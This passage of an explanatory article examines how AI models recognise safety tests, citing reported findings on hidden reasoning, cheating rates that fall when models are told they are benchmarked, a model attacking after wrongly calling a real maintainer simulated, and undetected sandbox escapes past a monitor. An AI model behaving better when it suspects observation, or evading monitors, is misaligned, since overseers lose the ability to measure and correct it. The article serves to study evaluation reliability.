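The 43% figure comes from examining the network's internal values, and the same method gave 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no recognition to near the American level within a few months.

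Testers can try to make a test look more like real use, but they have many clues to hide. In one experiment, AISI placed an open-source agent in an isolated environment and tried to conceal where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was. Even a replay of a real incident can look artificial. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, suspected a simulation so often that Järviniemi and colleagues excluded it from their analysis of the replays. In 89% of its runs in the new scenarios, it correctly stated in its reasoning that the tools' responses were fabricated.

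Most of these figures depend on what a model writes while it reasons, so they can miss any recognition the model leaves unwritten. This may become a bigger problem. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's December findings, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing any steps. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

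### What recognition shows about conduct

A model can raise the possibility that it is being tested and then act as it would have anyway, so the 96% figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaved well only because it suspected a test. Anthropic's published principles for Claude, which cheema quotes, include behaving the same whether or not it suspects a test.

However, the figure does limit what testers can learn. Let $r$ be the share of cases in which a model suspects a test, $u$ its rate of misconduct in those cases, and $v$ its rate in the others. The overall rate is

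$$r\,u + (1-r)\,v.$$

Suppose a model never misbehaves in cases it classifies as likely tests and misbehaves in 10% of all other cases. If it classifies 96% of test cases as likely tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.4%. If it classifies only 5% of real cases that way, the rate in use is 9.5%, about 24 times as high. More tests of the same kind would only make the 0.4% estimate more precise.

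Testers could look only at the cases where the model's output showed no suspicion of a test, but a set of 100 would contain about four. If the model behaved well in all four, its true rate of misconduct in such cases could still be as high as 53%, at 95% confidence. Those four cases might also be unusual in some other way, or the model might have suspected a test without its output showing this.

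A better approach is to change the model's belief about whether it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this with a task designed to tempt models to cheat. Half the runs began with an extra line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

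 peralice calls these results very tentative, and they come from a single task. If Fable 5.2 already suspected a test in some of the runs without the line, 34% is probably too low an estimate of how often it would cheat unobserved. cheema's complaint about the system card for Mythos 5.2 is that it reports how often the model recognised tests but gives little or no estimate of this effect.

The same uncertainty affects the comparison between Mythos 5 and Anthropic's newer models, which attacked far less often in AISI's scenarios but were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether training or test awareness explains the improvement. Both could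 have contributed, and their effects can't be separated using the attack rates alone.

Bad conduct in a recognised test is harder to dismiss, even if a developer argues that the model attacked only because it had correctly identified its targets as simulated. In July, Mythos 5 stated that a real maintainer was simulated, and its invalid arguments for this all supported the conclusion that let it continue. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, because a model that attacks whenever it identifies its targets as simulated is safe only if that identification is never wrong.

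The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that developers should rely less on tests before release and more on gradual release and live monitoring. Live monitoring covers real use, but it is becoming harder. AISI instructed models to try to escape from simulated isolated environments while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that in the weakest environment, 45% of the escape attempts made by a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused in 64% of its runs, so about 16% of all its runs ended in an undetected escape. The model's safeguards were off, and the monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complicated actions.
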